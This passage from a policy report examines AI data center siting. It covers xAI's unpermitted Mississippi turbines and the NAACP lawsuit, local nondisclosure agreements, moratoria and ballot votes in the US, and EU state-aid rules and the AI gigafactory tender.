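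Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, wrote to the judge in support of xAI, citing "vital state and national interests" and xAI's investment of about $20 billion in the state, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Gets Trump DOJ Backing*. Hardiman's *State of Mississippi defends Elon Musk’s Southaven turbines* reports that the state also argued the suit threatened its ability to regulate its own environment. This federalism argument is serious because Congress gave states the job of writing and running these plans, and companies can't safely rely on what a regulator tells them if a court can overrule the state's interpretation a year later. But Mississippi's plan is also a commitment to other states, whose residents breathe the same air and can't vote in Mississippi.

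xAI told the appeals court that an injunction would make Grok "effectively cease to function" and cost the company billions of dollars. It said the site also supported other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. This gives a judge a reason to hesitate over an injunction, but it has little to do with whether xAI needed a permit. It also shows how a company gains bargaining power by building first, since a refusal in July 2025 would have switched off nothing.

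### The October rulings

By September, Judge Debra Brown had not issued a written order on the government's request. The government treated the delay as a refusal and appealed on September 18 to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Mississippi. That court refused to pause the case, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026).

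On October 19, Judge Brown ruled that the appeal had been premature. She held that the EPA administrator may join the suit but that nothing in the Clean Air Act lets the government end it over the plaintiffs' objection. She wrote that Congress meant people to be able to sue even when governments decline to enforce the law "for whatever reason".

On October 30, she denied xAI's own motion to dismiss. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) quotes her three holdings:

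- The NAACP has a right to sue under the Clean Air Act.
- The turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's plan.
- The citizen-suit provision is constitutional. xAI had argued that only the executive branch may enforce federal law, but Judge Brown found that citizens who sue in their own name over harm to themselves are not using the government's executive power.

The judge agreed that the state had "fairly notified" xAI of its view that the turbines were exempt, but held that this view did not bind the court (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*).

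Neither ruling decided whether xAI broke the law. The October 30 decision removed xAI's main defense, so xAI will have a hard time winning on the basic permit claim. But the NAACP still has to prove the facts, including how much the turbines could emit, and the judge has to decide on any injunction, pollution controls or fines. xAI's reliance on the state's letter may reduce a fine, since courts consider good faith when setting one.

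Earthjustice's page on the case lists no later ruling or new appeal. A defendant usually can't appeal the denial of a motion to dismiss before the case ends unless the trial judge and the appeals court both allow it. A higher court may eventually want to settle the constitutional question.

### What a citizen suit can replace

Nearly every major federal environmental law allows citizen suits, so the outcome matters well beyond Southaven. *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*, an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, says that a win for the plaintiffs would confirm that a regulator's inaction, even with a state agency's approval, doesn't necessarily protect a company from private enforcement. Companies would then have a reason to get a permit even where officials tell them they don't need one, and a council or state that offered lax enforcement to attract a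 project couldn't fully protect it from lawsuits.

Still, the NAACP's suit has been slow. The first turbines arrived in August 2025, and 15 months later no court had ordered xAI to turn any off or to pay anything. xAI needed the turbines only until its permanent plant was ready, so it could lose the case and still have used them for nearly as long as it wanted.

The fines are also small for a company of this size, at most $124,426 a day for each violation. From August 1, 2025 to October 30, 2026, that comes to about $57 million per violation, or $170 million for the three violations in the NAACP's notice. This is less than 1 percent of the investment the governor cited. An injunction would hurt xAI far more, which is presumably why the company and two governments have fought hard to prevent one.

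A lawsuit also can't replace routine oversight. The plaintiffs needed public records, a plane with a thermal camera, satellite images and two legal organizations to establish roughly the basic information that a permit application would have contained. Most towns with an unpermitted power plant would not attract that much help. The NAACP's case doesn't cover noise, and Southaven residents filed a separate class action over it in June 2026, according to Ireland, a reporter for the Mississippi Free Press.

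### Whether it was regulatory arbitrage

The data center is in Tennessee and its power plant is in Mississippi. This split would be regulatory arbitrage only if xAI expected easier treatment in Southaven than in Memphis, and the evidence for that is mixed.

Shelby County and Mississippi had nearly the same written rules. Shelby County declared temporary turbines exempt several weeks before Mississippi did, and it had already let xAI run 35 of them for months. In July 2025, xAI's senior manager for infrastructure said the company would be "copying and pasting" what it had done at the first Colossus. xAI seems to have been repeating an approach that had worked rather than trying to escape a strict regulator.

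Differences in enforcement are better evidence of arbitrage. By the summer of 2025, xAI faced organized opponents in Memphis, a threatened lawsuit and an appeal against the county's exemption. In Southaven, it got a written exemption in four days with no public notice. The timing only partly fits this explanation, because MZX Tech registered to do business in Mississippi on May 16, a month before the NAACP threatened to sue in Memphis, although residents there had been protesting for much longer.

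xAI also had ordinary reasons to choose the site. It was near Colossus 2 and had room for a permanent 1.2-gigawatt plant. It had held a gas power plant before, so it was probably close to a pipeline and transmission lines. Mississippi's tax breaks might help explain why xAI later chose Southaven for a third data center, but they do little to explain why the turbines went there first.

xAI probably chose Southaven for the site and the speed. That speed depended on a permit exemption, but xAI had reason to expect one in either Tennessee or Mississippi. The case is closer to a race to the bottom than to arbitrage, although there is no sign that either state's regulator was reacting to the other.

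It is less clear whether competition for investment led to the exemption. No public document shows that Mississippi officials granted it because they feared xAI would leave, and they may simply have misread the law. There is stronger evidence that the state later chose not to use its authority at least partly to protect the project. By June 2026, the EPA had contradicted the idea that portable turbines are exempt, xAI had more than doubled the number on site, and the governor was defending the arrangement to a federal judge by citing $20 billion of investment.

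Mississippi had less reason to insist on a permit for the Southaven turbines because some of their exhaust drifts into Tennessee. The turbines power a data center in Memphis, but Shelby County's regulators have no authority over them because they are across the state line.

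## US counties and towns: secret negotiations, moratoria and votes

Some members of the Memphis city council learned about xAI's data center from the public announcement. In many other places, local officials know about a project months before voters do but have signed a contract not to discuss it. Counties, cities and townships control zoning in most of the United States, so they can usually refuse a data center before construction starts. Few tried to stop one before 2026, but hundreds then did within a year.

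### How a deal is made

A deal often starts with an anonymous offer for land. In March 2025, three men visited a farm in Mason County, Kentucky, and offered $10 million for its 250 acres. One said he represented a "Fortune 100 company" but wouldn't name the company or himself. He asked the owner to sign a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), a contract to keep the details secret, and the owner refused. Kainz (2025), in *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans*, an NBC News investigation, describes how the project went ahead without him:

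1. The buyers approached 20 landowners, and 18 signed contracts to sell if the project proceeds. The company could therefore reserve a large site before committing to the county.
2. The county attorney signed an NDA. Companies typically ask for one early, according to Bisnow, a real estate news outlet, while they discuss zoning, infrastructure and tax breaks but have not yet filed an application.
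3. The regional power cooperative received a request for transmission upgrades. Its records from July show a new customer planning a 2.2-gigawatt data center by 2031, which would use about as much electricity as 1.8 million homes. Mason County has 16,900 residents.
4. In August, officials told a public meeting that a developer was considering the county for a data center. The developer would still need a change to the zoning rules.

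One resident asked for the contracts and impact studies, and the county refused. It did not need the NDA to refuse, because Kentucky's public records law exempts documents about where a business might locate if nobody has yet disclosed the company's interest.

In the best survey of NDAs, the sociologist Eric Bonds and a student, Viktor Newby, sent records requests to every Virginia locality with a proposed or existing data center. Of the 31 localities, 25 had at least one NDA, according to the University of Mary Washington's *Bonds and UMW Student Share Research and Perspective for Virginia Mercury*. (News reports sometimes give this as 25 of 31 projects.) Kainz reviewed more than 30 proposals in 14 states and found that in most of them officials had signed NDAs and dealt with what looked like shell companies. That sample was not random, and reporters tend to hear about contested projects.

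Officials in some areas with many data center projects deny signing NDAs. *Wyoming Local Officials Say They Never Signed Data Center Nondisclosure Agreements* (McFarland, 2026) reports such denials from the mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, and the chair of the surrounding county's commission. But private development groups often recruit the companies, as the chamber did in Memphis, and if such a group signs an NDA, elected officials can truthfully say they didn't.

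### What secrecy does to oversight

The best-documented secret deal of 2026 is in Rapides Parish, Louisiana, the equivalent of a county. Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026) reconstructs it from public records. Members of the state's economic development agency signed NDAs with the developer, Applied Digital, in December 2024. The local board that negotiated the deal signed in January 2026. So did at least five state senators and the parish assessor, under the code names "Project Lightning" and "Project Pixel". On April 23 the board approved the $3.6 billion campus at a public meeting with little discussion, and the state announced it in May. At a town hall in June, officials and the company told residents that an environmental study had found negligible effects, but said they would not release it.

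An NDA can leave some officials better informed. The county attorney in Mason County said signing was the only way for officials to learn about the company's plans, and Louisiana's development secretary, Susan Bourgeois, argued that NDAs make companies more forthcoming. An official who knows the expected power demand can at least question it, but the agreement also keeps that official from asking outsiders for help. In Arizona, an NDA bound Pima County over Project Blue, an Amazon data center outside Tucson. The city's utilities would have supplied the water and power, yet Tucson's leaders said they were uninformed until late in the process. As a result, the city employed the people best able to check the water forecast but didn't have the forecast.

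NDAs leave officials' legal authority intact but can make it harder to use. Kainz found that many NDAs require a local government to disclose as little as the law permits, and to warn the company of records requests so that the company has a "reasonable opportunity to prevent disclosure". One Pima County supervisor said he did not know the NDA covered him until a developer's spokesperson called to accuse him of breaking it.

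Secrecy also weakens a county's bargaining position. A developer negotiating with four counties knows all four offers, while each county knows only its own. If the developer tells one county that another has offered $80 million in tax breaks, the first can't call the second to check. The Uptime Institute (2026), which advises the data center industry, acknowledges that NDAs and shell companies can help developers "play one location off against another".

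Competition explains much of this secrecy. Officials who sign NDAs cite fierce competition with rival cities, counties and states, according to Route Fifty (2025). Bourgeois said that without NDAs "our work, frankly, just doesn't happen". The director of Mason County's industrial development authority said he would like to tell people everything but feared that controversy would scare the company away. These officials withheld information to win a project, and the evidence that competition motivated them is much clearer than it is for Mississippi's permit exemption.

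Applied Digital's chief executive, Wes Cummins, gave securities law as another reason for NDAs. A new campus can move a listed company's share price, and an NDA keeps local officials from accidentally breaking insider trading rules. That is a good reason for secrecy before the announcement, but it doesn't explain why the environmental study was still secret a month later.

Not every project needs an NDA. In West Feliciana Parish, also in Louisiana, parish president Kenny Havard chose not to use them for a $10 billion data center now under construction. The parish posted the water and power agreements, the land appraisals and the signed contract on its website. Residents know what the tax breaks are, though they still worry about them and about water and noise. The example shows that Bourgeois's claim is too broad, but it doesn't prove that any county could insist on openness, because West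 Feliciana may have had an unusually good site.

Developers have also lost projects because of secrecy. In St. Charles, Missouri, the mayor spent months asking the backers of "Project Cumulus" for permission to share details, and they refused. Thousands of residents joined the campaign against the project, the backers withdrew, and in August 2025 St. Charles became the first American city to ban data center construction for a year. Tucson's council rejected Project Blue, and Pima County decided to end NDAs 90 days before any vote.

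Some companies and states have since moved to limit nondisclosure agreements (NDAs). Microsoft has promised to stop using them with local governments, according to Spotlight PA (2026), and in August 2026 Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, banned them for data center projects at the agencies he oversees. The North Dakota Legislative Council's *Other States' Regulations on Data Center Development* (2026) reports that Delaware's legislature sent its governor a ban covering the state, counties and cities, while similar bills stalled in nine states. Bills in Michigan and Ohio would fine officials up to $1,000. Ohio's would also void the agreement, which matters more because the company could no longer enforce it.

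### Who checks the developer's numbers

Many local governments were short of expertise before any developer arrived. In Douglas County, Kansas, a staff memo listed the county's ability to review highly technical proposals as a concern and said it might need outside experts, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Douglas County commissioners to weigh in on data centers and similar developments*. The county had started work on rules in July 2024. Its zoning code still didn't clearly define a data center in May 2026, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Commissioners weigh infrastructure limits as Douglas County begins discussing rules* (2026). Brookings warns that rural leaders may lack the staff and plans they need while developers press them to decide quickly.

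In a spring 2026 University of Michigan survey, 57 percent of Michigan local governments said guidance on negotiating with developers would be "very useful", and another 25 percent said "somewhat useful", according to CLOSUP's *Guidance on negotiating with data center developers would be useful*. These answers reflect officials' opinions and don't measure how many planners or engineers they have, and almost any government would accept free advice. Still, demand was lowest in places with fewer than 1,500 people (51 percent) and highest in those with 5,000 to 30,000 (about two thirds), perhaps because the smallest places expect fewer proposals.

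Competition makes these shortages more harmful. A county with one planner could handle a complicated application by taking a year to review it or by hiring a consultant, but officials who believe another county will say yes next month don't have time to do either.

### A year of restrictions

The largest study of local resistance is Miklian's inventory of 2,191 projects, compiled from four public sources and matched to a separate database of local restrictions. The study covers all 3,222 American counties and equivalents from January 2017 to October 2026. Local governments in 445 counties adopted 603 restrictions in that time, 534 of them in 2026. Many were moratoria, or temporary legal halts to new applications or approvals. The total may change somewhat because the database's compilers flagged 234 of the records for further checking.

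Of the 445 counties that adopted restrictions, 256 had no recorded data center project. Another 147 already had one when they adopted their first restriction, nine got one later, and for 33 the order is unclear. Counties with a recorded project were more likely to adopt a restriction: about 27 percent did, compared with 10 percent of those without. Counties without a project still make up most of the 445 because there are far more of them nationwide.

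Counties that adopted restrictions after a project was announced tended to do so quickly. Miklian counted 33 first restrictions in the month of the announcement or the next five months, nine in the following six months, and twelve in the second year. In an ordinary month, about one county in a thousand adopted its first restriction. In the first six months after an announcement, the monthly chance was 1.76 percentage points higher. That adds up to roughly one county in ten over the six months, so most counties with a new project did not restrict anything even in this peak period.

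Miklian also suggests that restrictions spread between neighboring counties through shared opposition groups. The evidence for this is weak, because the estimate for neighbors is based on five adoptions and its margin of error includes zero.

The rate was even higher in a Michigan survey, where 39 percent of local governments had a moratorium by spring 2026 and 33 percent were considering one, according to CLOSUP's *Does jurisdiction have a moratorium*. CLOSUP told places that do no planning or zoning to skip the question in its *Michigan Public Policy Survey (MPPS) Local Government Fiscal Tracking Survey* (2026), so the shares apply only to governments with some control over land use.

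### Whether restrictions stop construction

To see whether early restrictions worked, Miklian examined the 898 projects with a known county and announcement month. By October 2026, construction had started on 16 percent of the projects whose county adopted a restriction within six months of the announcement, compared with 47 percent of the rest.

Most of that difference probably comes from timing. Of the 110 projects with an early restriction, 86 were announced in 2026 and so had ten months at most to break ground. If every data center took a year to get from announcement to construction, none of those 86 would have started, with or without a restriction. A fairer comparison, between projects of similar size announced in the same month, shrinks the gap to 7.9 percentage points. The 95 percent interval runs from 16.75 points fewer starts to 1.99 points more, so the data are also compatible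 with no effect.

| Projects | Number | Construction started | Gap after adjustment, in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No early restriction | 788 | 370 (47%) | comparison group |
| Early restriction | 110 | 18 (16%) | −7.9 |
| Early restriction, opposition recorded first | 71 | 17 (24%) | −1.4 |
| Early restriction, no opposition recorded first | 39 | 1 (3%) | −20.2 |

Many restrictions also exempted the project that people were angry about. Birmingham, Alabama, paused applications filed after March 3, 2026, for facilities of 20 megawatts or more, but left two projects already in permitting under the old rules. Independence, Missouri, exempted a Nebius data center that was already under review. Miklian matched projects to restrictions by county, but a city's moratorium applies only within the city limits, so some of the 110 projects were never subject to the restriction they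 were matched to.

He had expected the fewest construction starts where residents organized before the vote, but the last two rows show the fewest where nobody had recorded any opposition. The difference is 18.8 points, with an interval from 6.7 to 31.1, so chance is an unlikely explanation. One reason may be that residents often organize once a developer files for a permit, when a moratorium on new applications comes too late. A council that acts before anyone protests may catch the project earlier. Residents may also not have bothered to protest against projects that were already failing. The result depends on 39 projects and on how well four databases recorded local protests.

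Developers cancelled 24 of the 110 projects. The restriction came before the cancellation in eight cases and in the same month in six. In the other ten, the cancellation came first, so the restriction can't have caused it. In the paper's abstract, Miklian presents early action as the most successful strategy for residents. The study supports acting before permits exist, because permits fix the rules that apply, but it doesn't yet show how many data centers the restrictions stopped.

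### Forty-two votes

On November 3, 2026, voters in 39 places across eight states decided 42 ballot questions about data centers and took the restrictive side on every one. Miklian reports that support for that side ranged from 60.1 to 88.3 percent, with a median of 77.2. Of the 32 binding questions, voters approved all 26 that proposed prohibitions, moratoria or conditions on developers, and rejected all six that would have allowed or assisted a project.

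Party made little difference. Of the 38 places matched to presidential results, 29 had voted Republican in 2024. The restrictive side won 79.7 percent of the vote in Trenton, Ohio, where Donald Trump took 77 percent of the two-party vote, and 82.4 percent in Granville, Ohio, where Kamala Harris took 64.7 percent.

These 39 places are not typical of the country, since questions usually reach the ballot where people already care about the issue. But seven of the questions were advisory measures to endorse development, and voters rejected those too.

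The votes also weaken the developer's threat to build elsewhere, because that threat worries officials but not residents who want the project gone. It works when a county commissioner decides quietly, but fails when residents can vote on the project or vote out the people who approved it. Making the project file public early therefore strengthens a county's bargaining position, even if the officials who signed the NDA think the opposite.

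Some communities do not want to refuse AI infrastructure projects. Mason County has lost population and jobs, and its development director said this was no time to be "overly picky". In a county like that, developers' threats to leave still sway many residents as well as officials.

### Where refused projects go

If some counties refuse data centers, developers may go to places with less news coverage, money or staff. Developers are moving into rural counties that have never had a data center, but Data Center Frontier's *The Rural Data Center Boom Comes Into Focus* attributes the move to the search for reliable power. Developers looking for power would go to rural counties even if no suburb had ever refused them. Testing whether refusals displace data centers would require following each developer from a refusal to its next site, which Miklian leaves to future research.

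Some indirect evidence supports the worry. In Michigan, CLOSUP found moratoria in 59 percent of places with more than 30,000 people but only 19 percent of those with fewer than 1,500. The share was 74 percent in urban places and 32 percent in rural ones. A developer that leaves a Michigan suburb is therefore less likely to face a moratorium in a small township, although 42 percent of the smallest places were considering one.

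Local news coverage seems to affect whether residents take part in local decisions more than whether councils restrict data centers. By the month a project first appeared in Miklian's records, journalists had covered it in 60 percent of counties with at least three news outlets and 40 percent of counties with fewer. In 15 counties they published the date of an upcoming hearing or vote, typically 12 days ahead, and residents took part in 11 of those counties. Route Fifty quotes a warning that councils can keep secrets for a very long time where few journalists or citizens pay attention. But counties with and without early coverage adopted restrictions at nearly the same rate over the next five months (11 of 82 and 10 of 82).

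Because 256 counties restricted data centers without having a project, a refused project has fewer places to go. Some refusals probably still push projects toward weaker counties, but nobody has measured how many, or compared the staff and budgets of the counties that receive them.

### States that overrule counties

West Virginia pre-empted local control of data centers in 2025 with House Bill 2014. Counties and cities may not apply their zoning, noise, lighting or land-use rules to a data center that the state certifies as "high impact", according to the West Virginia Legislature's *West Virginia Code §5B-2-21B* (2025). The West Virginia Division of Economic Development's *High Impact Data Center Program* (2025) also lists local building permits, inspections and licenses as requirements that do not apply. Without a permit file or an inspector on the site, the county loses information as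 well as authority. It keeps 30 percent of the tax revenue, according to The Dominion Post (2026).

Competition between states, rather than between counties, played a part in this law. The legislature passed it together with incentives to attract large companies, and E&E News' *Capital control* reports that local opposition to data centers was mounting at the time. The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers* describes a wider pattern in which local bans hinder states trying to attract developers. In *Pennsylvania's Power*, Sum and Woluchem (2026) argue against similar proposals in that state because, they say, the proposals bypass local accountability.

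Unlike West Virginia, most states still leave siting to local governments, according to the North Dakota Legislative Council, and two strengthened local control in 2026. South Dakota barred the state from limiting local power to regulate or prohibit data centers. Florida confirmed that communities may set stricter standards and deny projects, though it also lets development agreements stay secret for 12 months.

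Older zoning law, unrelated to AI or to competition for data centers, can also restrict local governments. In Michigan, a community can't permanently ban a land use if it has suitable land and there is a demonstrated need, according to Michigan Public's *Michigan communities are hitting pause on data centers* (2026). A Michigan township with a moratorium therefore eventually has to write rules that allow a data center somewhere.

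### Statewide pauses

Legislators in 15 states proposed statewide moratoria in 2025 and 2026. Maine came closest to being the first to enact one. LD 307 would have blocked data centers larger than 20 megawatts until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it on April 24, 2026. She wrote that a moratorium was appropriate, but that this one failed to exempt a project in the town of Jay with strong local support (Budion 2026, *Gov. Mills vetoes landmark data center ban*). The project was meant to help an area that had lost its mill. The following Wednesday the House voted 72 to 65 to override, 20 votes short of the required two thirds (News From The States). Mills said she would instead create a council to study the effects of data centers (Newsday).

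A statewide pause does not always protect local communities. Jay wanted the data center, so a moratorium without an exemption would have overruled the town, just as West Virginia overrules a county that doesn't want a data center.

New York's legislature passed a one-year moratorium in June, also with a threshold of 20 megawatts. It would have required developers to hold a hearing in the host community and disclose their energy and water use. Governor Kathy Hochul did not act on the bill and issued her own order on July 14, according to Hodgson Russ' *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S*. The order pauses discretionary state environmental permits for data centers of 50 megawatts or more until a state agency finishes a study of their effects on the grid, water, air and host communities. Hochul expects the study to take about a year, but the order sets no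 deadline, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026).

Even Texas, which forgoes over a billion dollars a year to attract data centers, has paused new grid connections for them. Governor Greg Abbott ordered the pause on August 3, and it lasts until the grid operator and the state's utility commission complete an audit (McGuireWoods (2026)).

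### Whether a pause builds capacity

A moratorium by itself gives a council time and some leverage, but it does not provide engineers. National Law Review notes that Michigan municipalities have used moratoria to revise their zoning and to delay or discourage projects they oppose. Many zoning codes do lack rules for data centers. Grand Blanc Township adopted a one-year pause in January 2026 partly because its code did not address them, according to *Michigan Moratoria*, part of the database that Miklian used.

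Some governments require a study as part of a moratorium. Baltimore County, Maryland, voted unanimously in February 2026 to stop data center permits until the end of the year at the latest, and told its planning board to deliver a study by October 1 on how to regulate data centers, according to S&P Global (2026). New York's order also requires a study, but assigns it to a state agency. A required study is a better sign that a government is working on regulation than a moratorium alone, because outsiders can check whether the study was delivered. Councils can also copy from each other. The Federation of American Scientists' *Before Breaking Ground* reviews 42 local ordinances and compares ten agreements in which developers promised benefits to a community.

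The accounts of these pauses describe studies and draft rules but no new planners or engineers, and a moratorium brings in no money to hire them. The pauses may also be too short to finish new rules. Birmingham gave itself 180 days, while Douglas County worked on its rules for nearly two years without finishing. Of the 603 restrictions in Miklian's main count, local governments had extended 46 and replaced 30 by October 2026, and 19 had expired. Most of the others were less than a year old.

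Since rejecting Project Blue, Tucson has been working on new rules for large data centers. The city held public meetings on them in February and March 2026, and its planning commission held a hearing in June, according to the city's *Regulations for Large-Scale Data Centers*. The commission then asked staff to review the public's comments and do more research before it took up the rules again.

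## EU member states bidding for data centers and AI gigafactories

The European Commission can block a subsidy before a company receives it, whereas no US federal agency reviews what a state offers a data center. National governments in the EU still compete for data centers, but often by offering things that do not need the Commission's approval, such as a quick permit or an early grid connection. Since 2025 they have also competed for places in a single EU program for AI gigafactories.

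### How the Commission checks a subsidy

State aid is an advantage that a government gives to particular companies out of public resources and that could distort competition and trade between member states. The EU treaties forbid it unless an exception applies. A government that wants to subsidize a data center goes through these steps:

1. It works out whether the measure is aid at all. Selling public land at the market price is not, and neither is a tax cut open to every company.
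2. It looks for an exemption. Aid of up to €300,000 to one company over three years needs no approval, and the same goes for several larger categories, including some aid for research and for investment in poorer regions.
3. Otherwise it notifies the Commission and waits. The Commission has two months for a first decision once the file is complete, and opens a longer investigation if it has doubts.
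4. The Commission asks whether the company would have gone ahead anyway, whether the sum is the least that would change its decision, and whether the benefits outweigh the harm to competitors.
5. If the government pays without permission and the Commission finds the aid incompatible with the rules, the government has to recover it with interest, going back up to ten years.

The fourth step covers the "but for" question before any money is paid, whereas American states have mostly asked it years later. Governments must also publish most awards above €100,000 with the recipient's name, while some American states keep even the totals secret. The reviewer is independent of the government making the offer, unlike the reviewer in China's fair competition review.

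In December 2023, for example, the Commission approved up to €1.2 billion in state aid from seven member states for 19 companies developing cloud and edge computing (processing data close to the user). It limited the aid to the gap between the projects' expected costs and earnings, and companies whose projects earn more than forecast must return part of it. This gives governments leverage after they have paid. But the decision covered research and first deployment, and a company would find it harder to show that the market won't build an ordinary data center.

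The Commission can also act against a member state's wishes. In 2016 it ordered Ireland to collect about €13 billion in back taxes from Apple. Ireland, which wanted to protect its reputation with investors, fought the order in court alongside Apple and lost in 2024. The United States has no comparable body that could make Virginia or Texas recover money from a company.

### What a government can still offer

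EU state-aid rules cover only advantages that use public resources. In PreussenElektra (2001), the EU's Court of Justice held that a German law forcing utilities to buy wind power at minimum prices was not state aid, because no state money was involved. Faster permits usually fall outside the rules for the same reason. Strict limits on subsidies may therefore push governments to compete by speeding up permit reviews instead, although nobody seems to have measured whether this happens.

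Electricity tax is a partial exception, because EU law sets a minimum rate for businesses of €0.50 per megawatt-hour. In 2017 Sweden cut the tax for data centers by 97 percent, to about that minimum, and Finland had a reduced rate at the same level. A 100-megawatt campus running all year would owe about €19.6 million at Finland's standard rate of €22.40 per megawatt-hour, but only about €0.4 million at the minimum. The EU minimum stopped both countries from cutting the tax further. Sweden ended its tax break in 2023, and Finland's government decided in 2025 to end its own. As with the American exemptions, each country acted alone, without a truce like the one between Kansas and Missouri.

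### The AI gigafactories

The EU defines a gigafactory as a data center that can train and run very large AI models and has at least three to four times as many advanced chips as the best existing public site. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), through which the EU and participating countries jointly buy supercomputers, runs the contest. It uses JUPITER, a German supercomputer with the equivalent of about 24,000 Nvidia H100 chips, as its benchmark.

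Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced the AI gigafactory plan in February 2025. An informal call for interest that June drew 76 proposals for 60 sites in 16 member states, according to the European Commission's *Overwhelming response as 76 respondents express interest* (2025). The respondents, whose names the Commission kept confidential, planned to acquire at least 3 million chips, according to Mobile World Live's *EU indicates strong interest in AI gigafactory push*. They were ready to invest more than €230 billion in total, but the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, cautioned that not all of it would materialize, according to Euronews (2025). Because the proposals were not binding, these figures measure enthusiasm more than demand.

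The formal call opened on July 30, 2026. It seeks up to seven gigafactories in at least seven member states, with over €20 billion of private money expected, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) sets out the terms and divides the sites into two sizes.

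| | Medium (four projects) | Large (three projects) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum chips at first, in H100 equivalents | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum chips after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Power for computing after expansion | 120 megawatts | 150 megawatts |
| EU money per project at first | €100 million | €200 million |
| Further EU money, not yet budgeted | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |
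| National money | at least as much as the EU's | at least as much as the EU's |

The EU's share also can't exceed 17 percent of the cost of the computing equipment. If the first phase of a large project needs €1 billion of equipment, the EU pays €170 million instead of €200 million, the host country pays at least €170 million, and the companies pay up to €660 million plus the cost of the building and its operation. The public money buys computing time for researchers, small firms and public agencies, and the governments pay over five years.

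The AI gigafactory program is often described as worth €30 billion. *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) breaks this down into €20 billion from companies and €10 billion from the EU and national governments. Most of the public money depends on the next EU budget, which starts in 2028. The EU has committed up to €1 billion for the first phase, which host countries are to match, so firm public money comes to about a fifteenth of the €30 billion.

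The timetable has slipped twice. Bids were due on November 12, 2026, but in October the Commission moved the deadline to December 3 after receiving none, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). Bidders for large contracts often file at the last minute, so the lack of bids three weeks before the deadline is weak evidence of low interest. In November the deadline for medium sites moved again, to February 4, 2027, while the deadline for large sites remained December 3. EuroHPC JU said some countries needed more time to complete their budgets and commit the money.

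Economía Digital's *La candidatura española para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026) reports that Spain's bid was far from ready in September. The Czech bidder, České Radiokomunikace, complained that another unexpected delay looked unprofessional and said Europe needed to invest instead of waiting for more paperwork, according to Sedlák's *Sliby vs. realita*, an article in the Czech technology press.

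### Whether one contest restrains the bidding

Several of the rules limit how far countries can outbid each other with money. If national commitments for a site exceed the EU's contribution, the countries must reduce them to match it or show that the excess complies with state-aid law. Bidders must declare any free land, equipment or staff from public bodies, and this support must also comply with state-aid law. A larger site receives no EU money beyond the ceiling.

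National governments also have no part in choosing the winners. In guidance written before the call, EuroHPC JU said that countries had to commit their money in advance and could not discuss the content of a bid with a particular consortium or reserve the money for a project located in a single country. One purpose of these rules is legal. A payment is state aid only if the decision to make it can be attributed to a state, so the less say a government has over who wins, the easier it is to treat its matching payment as a purchase.

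The rules allow public bodies to join a consortium bidding for an AI gigafactory. Spain's consortium includes a state company, SETT, and the regional government of Catalonia, and the Czech state has promised to invest in the program and assist České Radiokomunikace. A government that owns part of a bidder has a reason to help it with permits and grid access, and neither kind of help is recorded as a payment.

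The tender rewards such help, but only slightly. Of the 100 points for a bid's quality, the site (including land, zoning and permits) and the power supply are each worth up to 3.2, and a bid that scores below 2 on either is rejected. Energy efficiency and other sustainability measures are worth up to 4 points. "EU added value", which covers European technology and keeping control of data and operations within the EU, is worth up to 12, so a bidder can gain more from commitments on sovereignty than from a perfect site. The tender scores size separately. A medium bid gets 5 points for its first phase if it starts with 25,000 chips and 25 points if it starts with 50,000, which favors places that can connect a lot of power quickly.

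The contest probably also led more governments to offer money. The EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform lists 18 member states that signed the joint purchasing agreement, some of which might never have subsidized a large AI data center alone. Digital Watch's *Europe prepares formal call for AI Gigafactory projects* noted before the call that some countries would inevitably lose, and that von der Leyen had hinted at priority for those already hosting one of the EU's smaller AI factories. However, a country whose site isn't chosen owes nothing. Only the winner pays in the American contests too, but there is no cap on what it can offer.

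Governments can also gain by bidding together. A bid that spans several countries can score higher for its impact, and the hosts can share the required national payment. Nokia and four other companies plan to bid with sites in Finland, Estonia and Latvia and a fourth in Sweden, Stan reports. Three or four governments that might have competed for one project can each host part of it. The EU divides its funding among the sites in proportion to their chips, so if one site has 40,000 chips and the other has 10,000, the first gets four fifths of the money.

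On balance, the central contest limits what each country pays and draws more countries in, but it doesn't settle whether public money is needed. České Radiokomunikace is already building the largest data center in the Czech Republic and would expand it into a gigafactory if it wins. Two customers want tens of megawatts there, so at least some of that expansion might happen without public money.

### What the public gets to oversee

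The purchase contract gives the public side more control than most of the deals described so far. Payment starts only after the site passes a technical audit, continues for five years, and increases only if the operator has met its obligations. The public side largely avoids the weak starting position that hosts have in Vernon's model, because it has yet to pay most of the money when the companies finish building.

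A public governance body will have to approve changes of ownership and certain access agreements with foreign companies. It will also monitor what types of users the site serves, including those who rent capacity through a large cloud company. This helps with a gap in AI oversight, since grid applications don't show who is using the chips, but it won't reveal what anyone is training. Other authorities enforce the EU's AI Act, which also applies to users and operators.

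The promise of sovereignty has exceptions. Large foreign cloud companies may rent capacity in a gigafactory and sell services from it without meeting the same rules on where data stays, and nearly all the chips will come from American designers. *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), an opinion piece from the digital policy organization Open Future, criticizes the plan for using public money as guaranteed demand. The criticism has some merit because the public commitment comes before anyone knows how many European companies will rent the remaining capacity. China's empty computing centers also relied on expected demand from the state, although the EU requires private investors to risk most of the capital.

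### Ireland: from open door to conditions

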